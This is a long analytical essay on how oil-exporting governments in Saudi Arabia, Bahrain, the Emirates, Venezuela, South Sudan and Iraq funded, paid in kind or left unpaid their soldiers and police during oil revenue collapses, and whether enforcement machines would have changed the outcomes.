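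The kingdom has less capital spending left to cut than in earlier crashes. It made up about half of the budget in 1981 and 30 per cent in 2012. For 2027 it is 178 billion riyals, or 13 per cent, by the figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027 as growth set to rebound*. Cancelling all of it would not quite close the deficit, although the state's investment fund also pays for many projects outside the budget. Pay is a much larger item, costing 430 billion riyals in the first nine months of 2025, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, or about 570 billion over a full year at that rate. A long slump would therefore reach salaries sooner than in the 1980s. But non-oil revenue is now almost twice the military budget, so the king could pay his soldiers even if oil earned nothing for a while.

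The Gulf states differ in how well they can cope with lost oil income. Saudi Arabia can send oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and the Emirates have one that ends outside the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait and Qatar have no such outlet but have large savings. Bahrain has neither an outlet nor large savings and relies on its neighbours, who promised it $10 billion in 2011 and another $10 billion in 2018. MEED's *Oil surplus to test government spending in the Gulf* (2026) forecasts that lower prices and higher borrowing costs will squeeze oil companies' investment in the region.

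### The National Guard

Gulf rulers had ways to depend less on their own citizens as soldiers and police long before they could buy automated enforcement systems. One was to keep more than one army. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built parallel forces and relied on groups with special ties to the regime. A plotter who wins over one force still has to defeat the other, and he risks being reported if he approaches its officers.

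The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes that fought for the kingdom's founder. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1990 that the Guard had 25,000 men to protect the royal family against coups by the regular forces, which had perhaps 50,000. By 2013 it had more than 100,000 men and was larger and better led than the regular army, according to Brookings' *Saudi Arabia's Quiet Transition*. American advisers had trained it since 1975.

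This protection requires the kingdom to fund two sets of bases, weapons and commanders. Military and security spending averaged 32 per cent of the budget in the decade before 1993, though foreign threats account for much of that. The Guard also provides paid jobs for the tribes. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah promised 60,000 new jobs at the interior ministry, which expanded the police and placated the recruits' families.

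The Guard has a mixed record. Juhayman al-Otaybi, who led the armed seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, had served in it, and the government needed two weeks and French advice to retake the mosque. The Guard's commanders were also powerful princes. Abdullah ran it for almost half a century before passing it to his son Mutaib. In November 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed had Mutaib dismissed and detained in a Riyadh hotel, and the Guard did nothing to stop him. This helped Mohammed, but it showed that a force built to protect the family will not necessarily protect the prince who commands it.

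### Foreign police and soldiers

The other method is to hire men with no relatives among the protesters. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and largely keeps Shia, who are most of the country's citizens, out of the security forces. It recruits Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen instead, and many later receive housing and citizenship. A Pakistani policeman in Manama would probably lose his job and his home if the king fell, so he has a strong reason to obey.

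Bahrain's use of foreign recruits in its security forces worked in 2011, up to a point. Protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital in February. Riot police cleared it at night, killing four people, and soldiers fired on marchers the next day. The government then pulled its forces back, and the crowds returned. There was no large mutiny, but the king asked for help, and on 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police crossed into Bahrain. Two days later Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout for good while the Saudi and Emirati forces guarded important sites. A commission that the king appointed counted 35 deaths by mid-April, five of them members of the security forces. The foreign recruits had obeyed orders, but there were too few of them to make the king feel safe, and that spring recruiters advertised in Pakistan for more.

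The king used passports to secure loyal police. The opposition accused him of naturalising Sunnis to change the balance of the population, and the policy became one of the reasons people were protesting. Some crowds attacked Pakistani labourers who had nothing to do with the police.

In 2010 Abu Dhabi hired a company linked to Erik Prince, founder of the American security firm Blackwater, to raise a battalion of 800 foreigners, many of them Colombian, under a $529 million contract. Press reports in 2011 put the running cost at about $9 million a month, or $135,000 a year per man, although the soldiers earned only around $150 a day. The battalion could be used to put down unrest, and the planners avoided hiring Muslims because they doubted that Muslims would shoot other Muslims. The Emirates later sent Colombians to fight in Yemen. They still introduced conscription for their own young men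 in 2014, so an ambitious army needed citizens even when it could hire foreigners.

Machines would have made little difference to the Al Saud in either crash, because the soldiers kept their basic pay and never faced a crowd large enough to test their obedience. In Bahrain, armed machines might have held the Pearl Roundabout without Saudi help or new passports for foreign recruits, but the king would still have needed his neighbours' money and foreign companies to keep the machines working. Replacing Saudi guardsmen would take wages from the tribes whose loyalty the Guard is meant to secure, and fewer building projects are now left to cut instead. The Emirates, which already use cameras heavily, have the best reasons to switch, since they have large savings and few citizens to employ. At the price of Prince's battalion, they could, without being worse off, spend about $108 million a year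 on machines and technicians for every 800 foreign soldiers they replaced.

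## Venezuela and South Sudan after 2014: soldiers paid in kind and soldiers not paid

Unlike Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and South Sudan had few savings and few willing lenders when the oil price fell in 2014. In 2016 they cut military spending more deeply than any other oil exporters. Within a few years of the crash, Nicolás Maduro, who became president of Venezuela in 2013, was paying his soldiers a few dollars a month, and Salva Kiir, who has led South Sudan since its independence in 2011, was often not paying his at all. Neither army overthrew its leader. Maduro stayed in power until American troops seized him in January 2026, and Kiir was still in office that spring.

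### Venezuelan wages in dollars

Venezuela's oil exports earned about $75 billion in 2014 and about $25 billion in 2016. The oil price rose by about 60 per cent between 2016 and 2018, but Venezuela's output fell by more than a third, which cancelled out the gain. The state oil company, PDVSA, was short of money for its wells and was losing engineers to emigration. The United States barred Venezuela from new American loans in 2017 and placed sanctions on PDVSA in January 2019. By 2020 the country was producing about a fifth as much oil as in 2014.

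Maduro's government printed money to cover its budget deficit. By the end of 2018 prices were doubling every 26 days, according to *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* (2019), by the Organization of American States (OAS). At that rate a soldier who kept his pay for 30 days could buy less than half as much with it. The OAS is probably right to blame the government's policies, rather than the oil price, for most of the damage, since Saudi Arabia and Kuwait went through the same crash without hyperinflation. The OAS's own argument is that living standards kept falling after the oil price picked up in 2016. This is weak evidence, because Venezuela's output was falling and the higher price brought in little extra money.

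Soldiers still received their bolívars, as Soviet and Algerian soldiers had received roubles and dinars. Estimates of their pay in dollars differ widely. The Daily Herald's *In run-up to Venezuelan election, more soldiers dissent and desert*, a Reuters story from May 2018, gives minimum pay as $2 a day, or about $60 a month. Rocío San Miguel, a military analyst in Caracas, put monthly pay at $2 to $12, according to Fox News' *Empty stomachs drive Venezuela soldiers to desert in droves*. The exchange rate probably explains the gap. The official rate at the time valued the bolívar at more than ten times its street price, so pay worth $60 at the official rate would have been worth less than $6 at the street rate.

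Later figures come from Crisis Group's *Venezuela’s Military Enigma* (2019), by a conflict research organisation, and from Diálogo Américas' *Maduro increases service members’ salaries*, published by the US military, probably in late 2020:

| Date | Monthly pay near the bottom | Monthly pay near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | $2 | $12 |
| Mid-2019 | A little over $2 | At most $10, for a general |
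| November 2020 | About $5, for a new lieutenant | $17, for a major general |

In 2018 base pay in Colombia's army started at $75 a month and in Mexico's at $300.

Low oil income alone does not explain such wages. Paying 150,000 soldiers $12 a month cost $21.6 million a year, less than half a day's oil exports even in 2018. Paying them all the Colombian starting wage would have cost $135 million, or about two days' exports. Some of the oil brought in no cash because it went to China to repay loans, but Maduro could still have afforded to pay his army more. He may have feared that millions of teachers, nurses and pensioners would demand the same. He could also reward the most important officers at very little cost to the budget.

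### Food, petrol and gold for the officers

Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor and a former army officer, had already given the armed forces a large part in running the economy. Maduro, a civilian with less money and less charisma, gave them a larger one. According to Crisis Group, the government set up about 14 military companies between 2013 and 2017, in fields from farming to insurance, and officers headed at least 60 of the 576 state companies. A later study by the Miranda Center for Democracy found 44 companies, foundations and services under the defence ministry, including a bank, according to Curaçao Chronicle's summary, *Maduro Secured Military Loyalty by Tying Armed Forces to Venezuela’s Economy* (August 2026).

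Food was among the most lucrative businesses. From 2016 the defence ministry oversaw the supply of food and medicine, including subsidised parcels for six million families. That year a food importer could buy dollars from the government at 10 bolívars each, while the black market charged about 1,000. Suppose an officer, or a businessman who shared the profit with him, obtained $1 million to import rice. The 10 million bolívars he needed would cost him about $10,000 on the black market. If he spent half the dollars on rice and kept the rest, he made $490,000 before selling any rice. As the bolívar collapsed, soldiers' wages lost their value, but the gap between the two exchange rates widened, so permission to buy dollars at the official rate became worth more.

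Petrol offered a similar profit. Venezuelan drivers paid almost nothing for it, Colombians paid close to the world price, and the National Guard controlled the border crossings. A tanker of 30,000 litres, sold in Colombia at 50 cents a litre, would bring in $15,000, which a general on $10 a month would take 125 years to earn. In 2016 the government opened a large region south of the Orinoco river to mining, declared it a military economic zone, and let an army company, CAMIMPEG, extract minerals there. The army controlled security around the mines, so soldiers could charge miners for letting people, fuel and gold through. American prosecutors have accused several senior officials, including Maduro, of helping cocaine traffickers, which he denies.

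Such payments in kind suited Maduro better than high wages would have, because they kept their value when prices rose and he could withdraw them from one man at a time. The Rio Times reported that only a few officers had such privileges, and that the privileges depended on post, not rank. A junior officer who had resigned told Crisis Group that middle-ranking officers fought "tooth and nail" for administrative jobs, while few wanted to command troops. A general who had grown rich on food or petrol also had reason to fear that a new government might put him on trial.

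Paying soldiers in kind did damage elsewhere. In late 2017 Maduro put a National Guard general with no oil industry experience in charge of PDVSA. Output kept falling, so giving the post as a reward may have reduced the oil rent further. By 2019 Venezuela had, by one estimate, more than 2,000 active and retired generals and admirals, compared with well under 1,000 in the far larger American forces. Only two to four of its 23 Sukhoi fighter jets could reportedly fly.

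### Deserters

Ordinary soldiers had few chances to profit, and many went hungry. Reuters' *In run-up to Venezuelan vote, more soldiers dissent and desert* (2018) cited internal military documents showing that the authorities detained 172 soldiers for treason, rebellion or desertion in the first four months of 2018, compared with 196 in all of 2017. Many more left without being caught. Caracas Chronicles' *‘Becoming a Guard Is the Worst Thing I Have Done’* (2019) counted about 4,300 guardsmen who went absent without leave over the four years to early 2019. At least 10,000 soldiers had asked to retire by March 2018, according to BloombergQuint's *Venezuelan Soldiers Said to Desert in Droves With Vote Ahead*.

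Hunger was only one reason soldiers deserted. In 2017 the National Guard fought protesters almost daily for four months, and desertions surged. Jackssel Mujica, a guardsman who fled to Colombia, told the reporter Ofelia Harms that he could no longer bear his orders, because friends and relatives were among the people he had to tear-gas, "and they were all protesting because they were starving". He would face ten years in prison if he went back. He was sending home about three dollars almost every day, which in four days equalled a month's pay for the best-paid soldiers in San Miguel's range.

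Men like Mujica were the most likely to join a mutiny, but they could leave for Colombia instead. Their departure relieved the army of soldiers it could hardly feed and removed some of the people who might have turned their weapons on Maduro. Those who stayed had often found other income or were more afraid of being caught.

### The call to the army in 2019

In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-controlled parliament, claimed the presidency with US support. He offered amnesty and future employment to officers who would help restore democracy. On 23 February his supporters tried to bring food and medicine across the borders with Colombia and Brazil, hoping that commanders would let them through. The commanders kept the borders shut. Crisis Group counted about 1,400 men who defected to the two countries around that time, nearly all of low rank. They made up about 0.4 per cent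 of Venezuela's 365,000 soldiers and police.

Guaidó tried again on 30 April, when he appeared in Caracas before dawn with a small group of soldiers and called for an uprising. General Manuel Cristopher Figuera, the head of the intelligence service SEBIN, was the only senior officer to join him. Cristopher Figuera later said that the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, had known of the plan. Padrino stayed with Maduro, the uprising ended within a day, and about 25 of the soldiers asked for asylum in Brazil's embassy.

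Guaidó said that 80 to 85 per cent of officers wanted a change of government. He may have been right, but an officer could safely act on that wish only if he knew others would join him. All six coup attempts since Venezuela's last military dictatorship ended in 1958 had failed, and the penalties were severe. In June 2019 a navy captain, Rafael Acosta Arévalo, died of torture after being arrested on conspiracy charges.

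The amnesty offer was also poor. Crisis Group found that many officers saw it as an insulting American ploy, and that some believed in Chávez's doctrine, which they had been taught for their whole careers. The amnesty covered only past acts, and an officer with a share in food imports would have lost it under a government that planned to audit them. Guaidó had no comparable income to offer, and some hardliners on his side refused to accept the commanders' economic power.

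Maduro divided the top posts between his own followers and those of Diosdado Cabello, the second most powerful man in the government. Neither faction could easily plan a coup without the other finding out. The opposition could appeal to soldiers over their low pay, but hungry privates could not overthrow Maduro without commanders, who had other sources of income.

### Armed civilians and Cuban advisers

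Maduro could also call on the *colectivos*, armed pro-government groups in poor districts of Caracas and other cities. They rode into protests on motorcycles and attacked the crowds, which spared the government from ordering soldiers to do it. Many members lived on state jobs, food distribution and extortion, so they too were paid in kind.

The government claimed that the National Militia had 1.6 million members at the end of 2018, but one analyst doubted that more than a tenth had serious military training, and members mostly helped to produce and hand out food. In August 2019 Maduro brought some 30,000 of them into the regular forces, which reportedly angered officers. A general who seized the palace would have had to face the *colectivos* and Colombian guerrillas near the border, which made a coup look more dangerous even to officers who disliked Maduro.

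Sources disagree about how much Cuba contributed. Opposition and American sources put the number of Cuban security personnel in Venezuela at up to 25,000, while Cuba denied any part in security operations there. Crisis Group judged that Cuban expertise had been critical in teaching the government to detect signs of rebellion, and reported that 15 to 20 Cubans guarded Maduro himself. Cristopher Figuera called the Cuban role inside military intelligence "a myth". He was then living in the United States and had no obvious reason to protect Maduro or Cuba, so his denial deserves some weight. But even a few advisers could have taught Venezuelans to spy on their own barracks. Informers cost little, and they can stop a plot while officers are still sounding each other out.

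### How Maduro's rule ended

On 3 January 2026 nearly 200 American troops, supported by more than 150 aircraft, entered Caracas by helicopter and seized Maduro and his wife. They took the couple to New York to face drug charges, according to *Military remains loyal to regime as Hegset says 200 troops entered Caracas* (Terra Daily, 2026). No Americans died. *Venezuela’s military buries soldiers killed in Maduro operation* (Garcia Cano, 2026) reported that the Venezuelan army began burying dozens of its dead days later.

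Soldiers' pay does not seem to have decided the outcome. Barráez (2026), in *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar*, writes that on 28 December Padrino proposed cancelling Christmas leave and raising readiness across the country, and that Maduro ignored him. Higher pay would not have brought back the soldiers on leave. Years of poor pay and neglected equipment may have weakened the defences, but even a well-paid Venezuelan army could hardly have kept American forces out. The United States had also offered a $50 million reward for Maduro, more than his whole army earned in two years at 2018 wages. It is not publicly known whether anyone close to him tried to earn it.

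The army accepted Maduro's replacement at once. On 4 January Padrino recognised the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, whom the Supreme Court had appointed acting president for 90 days, according to Vanguard's *Venezuela military tells population to resume normal activities* (2026). Later that month he handed her the baton and sword of the independence leader Simón Bolívar and swore "absolute loyalty" while more than 3,000 soldiers and police filed past, according to TRT World's *Venezuela's military and police pledge loyalty to interim president*. In July she was still acting president and defended the soldiers' work after an earthquake, according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez protagoniza un acto militar característico de Nicolás Maduro* (2026).

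Venezuela thus changed its leader without a regime failure. The generals owed their companies and permits to the system Maduro had headed, and Rodríguez could let them keep both. Donald Trump said she could stay as long as she cooperated, above all by giving the United States access to Venezuela's oil, so she depended on a foreign government more than Maduro had.

Military pay was still a grievance that autumn. *Militares retirados en protesta rompen el silencio* (Barráez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 retired officers and soldiers protested outside the armed forces' social security institute over their pay, Christmas bonuses and benefits. The headline quotes a description of them as "practically destitute". The head of the institute received them, but they had no date for a meeting with the defence minister. Retired soldiers have less to fear than serving ones, so their protest may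 give some idea of what serving soldiers would say if they dared.

### South Sudan's army as a payroll

South Sudan's rulers used army wages to keep the peace among themselves. After the 2005 agreement that ended the war with the government in Khartoum, they brought rival militias into the army and paid them to stay. Wages took up roughly four fifths of the army's budget, and a private earned about $220 a month by 2011. In the first year of independence, the country produced almost 350,000 barrels of oil a day, which earned the government more than $3 billion, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on South Sudan* (2025).

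South Sudan's arrangement failed before the oil price fell. In January 2012 the government shut its own wells in a dispute with Sudan over pipeline fees, and exports stopped for more than a year. In December 2013 the army split between supporters of Kiir and supporters of Riek Machar, the vice-president he had dismissed, and a civil war began. When the price crashed the following year, South Sudan was paying Sudan a fixed fee of about $25 for every barrel that crossed its territory. After the fee, a barrel sold for $100 left $75 to share with the oil companies, and a barrel sold for $35 left $10, so a 65 per cent fall in the price reduced the remainder by 87 per cent.

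The army's share of the budget fell from 42 per cent in 2014 to 22 per cent in 2016, by Tian's figures. The army spent most of its money on wages and had few weapons contracts to postpone, so the cut had to fall on the soldiers. Much of it came through the exchange rate. In December 2015 the government let the South Sudanese pound float, and the price of a dollar rose from about 3 pounds to more than 18. The value of a 600-pound wage fell from about $200 to about $33. The government raised wages soon afterwards, but prices rose faster, and many soldiers waited months for their money.

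By mid-2016 violence against civilians was part of how South Sudan's government rewarded the men who fought for it. In March 2016 UN human rights investigators reported that militias fighting beside the army stole cattle and abducted and raped women as a form of payment. When fighting broke out in the capital, Juba, that July, government soldiers looted about 4,500 tons of food from a UN warehouse.

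### The arrears of 2023 to 2025

In February 2024 a pipeline that carries most of South Sudan's oil to the Red Sea ruptured in a war zone in Sudan, and exports fell by about 70 per cent. The arrears had already begun. Small Arms Survey (2025), a research organisation in Geneva, reports that the government had paid hardly any salaries since November 2023. By March 2024 soldiers and civil servants had gone nearly six months without pay, according to Radio Tamazuj's *South Sudan government to pay one month salary arrears as economy bites*, which would put the start a little earlier still. ABC News' *As South Sudan's oil revenues dwindle* counted nine months that summer. Payments came one month at a time:

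| When | Pay owed | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nearly six months | Promised one month's pay |
| August 2024 | Nine months | Promised soldiers their pay for December 2023 |
| Some months later | Nearly 12 months | Began paying one month |
| February 2025 | More than a year, for many | Promised to clear the debt and to pay on the 24th of every month |
| July 2025 | Still late | Soldiers complained that it had not kept the promise |

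The third row comes from Radio Tamazuj's *Government starts paying one-month salary arrears to civil servants*, and the last from Sudans Post's *Bol Mel’s hollow salary promise fails to appease desperate soldiers* (2025).

The longer the government delayed paying its soldiers, the less their wages were worth in dollars. After a large rise in the 2023–24 budget, the lowest-ranking soldier earned about 30,000 pounds a month and a general 115,000 (Hawari, 2024, *Army to receive one-month salary for December 2023*). The lower wage was worth $15 at the black-market rate of March 2024, and less than $7 at the official rate a year later. Small Arms Survey notes that even when wages arrived they made little difference in Juba, where inflation reached 600 per cent in 2024.

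### Where the money went

The government could have paid its soldiers. The UN Panel of Experts on South Sudan found that salaries for all soldiers, police and civil servants came to 53 billion pounds a month, or $11.8 million. Even after the rupture, the state was exporting one cargo of crude a month, worth around $45 million, and collecting $11–13 million from other sources. Paying all the salaries would therefore have taken about a fifth of its income.

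In the financial year that ended in June 2024, South Sudan's government took in more than it had planned but paid less than half of its salary budget. Its accounts record 1.4 trillion pounds, more than half of all spending, only as "unallocated payments". The payment software broke down, which explains part of this. Sudan Tribune reported a UN human rights commission's finding that the ministry of presidential affairs received $557 million over the four years to June 2024, nearly six times its allocation. That is about $139 million a year, almost the same as a year's payroll. UN News' *Government corruption fuels human rights crisis in South Sudan, independent panel finds* (2025) quotes the commission as blaming "brazen predation" by the political elite.

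South Sudan's soldiers were still waiting for their wages in July 2025, even though oil exports through the damaged pipeline had resumed that year. The government delivered 22 cargoes worth more than $731 million in the first ten months of 2025, according to GTR's *South Sudan sold US$731mn of oil despite debt arrears* (2026). It took a loan of $25–30 million in advance for each cargo.

The payroll looks affordable partly because inflation had made it so small. Paying even 100,000 soldiers the 2011 wage of $220 a month would cost $264 million a year, only 14 per cent of the $1.9 billion budget for 2025–26 reported by the United Nations (2026). The government could therefore restore a living wage if it collected the planned revenue and spent it as planned. That looks unlikely, since parliament approved the budget more than eight months into the year it covered.

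### How unpaid soldiers lived

Soldiers in South Sudan earned money near their barracks. Many made charcoal or carried it to Juba in army vehicles. In February 2025, according to the UN Panel, a large sack cost 10,000–12,000 pounds in the countryside and 50,000–60,000 in Juba. A soldier who moved one sack could therefore make more than a private's monthly wage. Other soldiers dug for gold or guarded illegal loggers, who paid local officials and security men up to $5,000 for a truckload of hardwood.

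Checkpoints were an even simpler way to collect money. In January 2025 an army spokesman admitted that more than 50 stood along the Nile between Juba and Malakal, though he blamed opposition forces for 33 of them. On the Sobat river, men at checkpoints took $100 to $300 from each boat. The fees raised food prices in a country where more than half the people were short of food.

Some units mutinied. On 18 January 2025 soldiers, police and intelligence personnel in the eastern town of Pochalla broke into an armoury and fired into the air for ten hours because they had not been paid. The authorities restored order within days and flew the mutineers to Juba. Opposition fighters joined the government's army in the hope of getting onto its payroll, and some groups broke away to trade on their own. According to allAfrica, South Sudanese were fighting in Sudan's civil war in March 2024 beside the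 Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. South Sudan's army denied that they were its soldiers.

### Why nobody removed Kiir

By October 2024 the situation "seemed ripe for revolt", according to Small Arms Survey. One reason no revolt came is that a unit with a checkpoint could make money the same day by staying put. To march on Juba, it would have had to leave the road to a rival and fight the president's guards for a treasury that might be empty. Many soldiers were angry with the government, but the units that might have joined against it were competing for the same roads and forests. In January 2025 government troops tried to close opposition checkpoints in the west of the country, and the two sides fought over them for weeks.

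The government also seems to have treated the forces closest to the president better. In June 2026 the UN Security Council (2026) asked for the unified army promised in the 2018 peace agreement to be paid regularly, in line with government spending on the National Security Service and the presidential guard, which suggests that those two forces had been getting more. Many of the 53,000 men who graduated into the unified army in 2021 and 2022 had drifted away for lack of pay and food. They might have become a force loyal to neither faction, which may be why neither tried very hard to pay them.

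Kiir dealt with his commanders one by one. Between October 2024 and March 2025 he replaced the heads of the three most powerful security forces and two of his five vice-presidents. Among those dismissed was Akol Koor Kuc, who had run the feared internal branch of the National Security Service since independence. When soldiers came to move him from his house in November, his guards fought them for about three hours. This was the closest thing to an armed challenge in the capital while wages were in arrears, and it was over his post rather than pay. Kiir also offered defectors army ranks and places on the payroll, including places for up to 21,900 followers of one defector. These places had value even when wages went unpaid, probably because they gave armed men a legal reason to keep their weapons and a chance of back pay.

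Kiir's rule nevertheless weakened. In March 2025 armed Nuer youths overran the garrison at Nasir, near the Ethiopian border, and Ugandan troops arrived in Juba to support him. Fighting was still going on a year later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Concerning South Sudan Discusses Final Report* (2026). His unpaid soldiers did not overthrow him, but they could not control the country, so he relied more on a foreign army.

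### What machines would have changed

With machines to enforce their rule, Maduro would not have had to give soldiers food contracts, and Kiir would not have had to let them collect tolls on a stretch of road. Maduro could also have used drones to gas people whose relatives in the security forces refused to do it. But his concessions mostly went to commanders, and whoever commanded the drones would probably have wanted the same. A South Sudanese soldier whose wages stop can sell charcoal and keep his rifle, so Kiir had an army of sorts for almost nothing, whereas a drone without batteries and spare parts is as useless as Venezuela's grounded Sukhoi jets. Judging by what went to his own ministry, Kiir could have afforded the machines, although a UN arms embargo would have made them harder to buy. Villagers would have paid fewer tolls, but they might have faced more air attacks, which the army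 was already using heavily in 2025. The government still needed men on the ground, since attack helicopters and armed barges had not saved the garrison at Nasir.

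## Iraq in 2026: when oil income stops and the payroll does not

Unlike South Sudan's government, which had the money to pay its soldiers but did not, Iraq's government ran short of money in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, and most of Iraq's oil could no longer leave the Gulf. The cause was a blockade rather than a price crash, but Iraq is the most recent case of a state that depends on oil income and cannot pay its wages on time.

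Iraq also has no single ruler. Voters elect a parliament, and the parties divide the ministries among themselves. Besides the army and the police, Iraq has the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), a state body made up mostly of Shia militias that formed in 2014 to fight Islamic State, and the Peshmerga, the soldiers of the autonomous Kurdistan Region. Ali al-Zaidi, who became prime minister in May, is formally commander-in-chief, but many of these men also answer to a party, a militia leader or Iran.

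### The loss of exports

In January 2026 Iraqi economists were worrying about the oil price. In *The $55 floor*, an article by the Iraqi news agency Shafaq News, the economist Mustafa al-Faraj said that salaries were safe as long as oil stayed at $55 a barrel. The oil expert Hamza al-Jawahiri was more accurate, warning in the agency's *Oil revenue volatility exposes Iraq’s budget vulnerabilities* (2026) that closing the Strait of Hormuz would be an economic catastrophe for Iraq.

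Iraq exported about 100 million barrels in February and earned $6.8 billion, according to The National's *Iraq struggles with July salary payments* (2026). In May and June together it exported about 32 million barrels and earned about $2.3 billion. That works out at $68 a barrel in February and $72 in May and June, so the whole loss came from lower export volume. Average monthly income fell by 83 per cent, far more than if the price had halved.

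Saudi Arabia made up part of its loss in 1986 by selling more, but Iraq had hardly any way to export its oil except through the strait. In July, 7 million of the roughly 42 million barrels it exported went through a pipeline to the Turkish port of Ceyhan. A new agreement with Turkey provides for 750,000 barrels a day, about a fifth of what Iraq exported in February, but Iraq has to bring much of that oil to the pipeline by tanker. Iran had promised to let Iraqi cargoes through the strait, but officials in Baghdad said it stopped some of them.

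### Wages, bank loans and reserves

About 15 million Iraqis, a third of the population, receive a state salary, a pension or welfare, according to Shafaq News' *15 million reliant on state income strain Iraq’s dinar and 2027 budget* (2026). These payments cost about 7.8 trillion dinars a month, then worth about $6 billion. Oil income covered less than a fifth of that in May and June. In the first half of the year, pay and welfare cost 8.7 trillion dinars more than the government's entire revenue, according to figures in Shafaq News' *Baghdad salary, welfare spending reaches $34B in H1* (2026).

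On 30 July the finance minister, Falih Sari, told a member of parliament that he had recently paid out about 3 trillion dinars, held 1.5 trillion in cash and was still 3.3 trillion short, according to Shafaq News' *Baghdad needs $2.5B+ to complete salary, pension payments* (2026).

The government planned to borrow more than 3 trillion dinars from private banks to pay August's wages, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq turns to bank borrowing to cover August salaries amid oil-revenue collapse*. The banks buy debt from the Finance Ministry, and the central bank then buys that debt from them for cash, which they can lend again. In effect, the central bank creates much of the money. An adviser to the banks' association thought this could keep the state funded until the end of the year.

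The new dinars ultimately cost Iraq dollars. Employees spend their wages largely on imported goods, which importers pay for with dollars bought from the central bank. Oil income normally replaces those dollars, but in 2026 it did not. The central bank's reserves fell from $97.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $91 billion at the end of May and $80.6 billion at the end of July. At the pace of June and July, they would have lasted about 15 more months. Iraq could therefore still pay for its imports, and its immediate shortage was of dinars in the treasury.

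Borrowing did not bring the wages in on time. A Kurdish member of parliament quoted in Alsumaria's *الكشف عن أسباب تأخر الرواتب* (2026) said that federal employees had waited 40 days for the pay they received in early July. Shafaq News' *Liquidity squeeze delays Iraq September salaries* (2026) and Shafaq News' *Cash shortage delays Iraq’s October salary funding* (2026) follow the delays into the autumn:

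| Pay for | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Federal staff received it in early July, after about 40 days; the Kurdistan Region was still waiting on 12 July |
| July | The ministry started paying on 28 July; some ministries were still waiting on 5 August |
| August | The money came near the end of the month, and for some staff in early September |
| September | No ministry had its money by 21 September |
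| October | The ministry had still not released the money on 24 October |

### Who received their wages first

According to a Finance Ministry source quoted in Shafaq News' *بدءاً من الحشد والأجهزة الأمنية.. المالية العراقية تباشر بدفع رواتب الموظفين تدريجياً*, a state bank began paying salaries to PMF members on 28 July. Soldiers, police and other security staff were to follow within hours, and civilians after them. The ministry confirmed only that it had started paying. The government may have paid the PMF first because it feared the militias, or only because the bank had their list ready.

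A day later, half of Iraq's state institutions had not received their July pay, according to Kurdistan24's *عجز بـ 4 تريليونات دينار ونقص في السيولة يؤخران صرف رواتب* (2026). Soldiers and police therefore waited days, while teachers and engineers waited a week or more. The later delays probably affected soldiers and police too, since "no ministry" on 21 September includes the defence and interior ministries.

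Former soldiers and police fared worse than serving forces. Iraq has 1.221 million military retirees, according to Shafaq News' *MP* (2026). Sari was still collecting cash for pensions after the serving forces had started to receive their wages. Hadi al-Abadi, a retired police officer in Diyala province, said in Shafaq News' *Delayed public salaries push Iraq’s Diyala families into debt* that if the delays continued, "there will be nothing left to cut".

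Among state workers, those on temporary contracts waited longest for their pay. In August contract staff in Diyala were about to start their ninth month without pay, according to Shafaq News' *Diyala workers demand eight-month salary arrears*. Building firms were still waiting for payment when al-Zaidi announced 1.5 trillion dinars, about $1 billion, for finished projects in November (Lee 2026, *Iraq to Release $1bn to Pay Contractors*). The state company that buys Iraq's medicines had received 15 per cent of its budget by August.

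### Who protested

Most of the protesters were civilians. On 5 August university staff demonstrated in several provinces, according to Shafaq News' *Salary delays spark protests across Iraqi universities*. Electricity workers demonstrated the same day. Some said they earned 300,000 dinars a month, about $230, and received even that in instalments, according to Kurdistan24's *Iraqi Electricity Ministry Employees Protest Delayed Salaries*. Later that month protesters blocked the highway from Hilla to Baghdad.

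The risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft counted 44,763 protest incidents between April and June, up from 5,806 in the same months of 2025, according to Shafaq News' *Protests spread across Iraq over jobs, unpaid salaries* (2026). Most of the increase came before the July wage delays, so they can explain only part of it. Many protesters were demanding permanent jobs, as they had for years.

There is no known protest, mutiny or wave of desertions over pay in the army or the police. The closest case was in August, when wounded PMF members and the families of men killed in service held a sit-in outside the pension authority in Baghdad. Shafaq News' *PMF families rally in Baghdad for overdue benefits* reports that they wanted overdue benefits and the same pension rights as soldiers and police. Some protesters clashed with the security forces guarding the building, who had presumably been paid before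 them, and people were injured.

The soldiers' calm is weak evidence that armies tolerate late pay. Iraqi soldiers waited days or weeks for wages that could still buy something when they arrived, while soldiers in South Sudan waited most of a year.

### Paymasters in Tehran and Washington

A government that pays its armed men late may lose them to someone who pays on time. Iraq seemed especially exposed to this risk because Iran had long supported several of the militias. A 2016 law put the PMF under the prime minister, but Taqi (2026) explains in *Who Holds the Keys to Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces?* that others contest his control in practice. Factions such as Kataib Hezbollah, which is separate from the Lebanese Hezbollah, have some fighters on the PMF's payroll and others paid by the faction's own leaders.

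In 2026 Iran's side of this arrangement failed first. Hussein (2026), in *Iran's Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks*, reported in November that most fighters in Kataib Hezbollah and two other factions had gone at least two months without pay. The minority registered with the PMF were still paid. The evidence is thin because Hussein relies on three fighters and two relatives of fighters, but they were describing their own household income. Iran was fighting a war under a naval blockade and heavy sanctions, and some reports said the missing salaries had gone to its Revolutionary Guard.

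Iraq's government had set a 30 September deadline for bringing the factions' weapons under state control. On 20 November it announced it had taken control of Jurf al-Sakhar, Kataib Hezbollah's stronghold in Babil province, south of Baghdad. Five days later government troops had not entered the group's positions, according to Kurdistan24's *Hezbollah Fighters Stay Put in Jurf al-Sakhar* (2026). Its unnamed sources said the fighters were moving onto the PMF payroll instead of leaving. If so, al-Zaidi gave state wages to men he had meant to disarm while contract teachers in Basra went unpaid.

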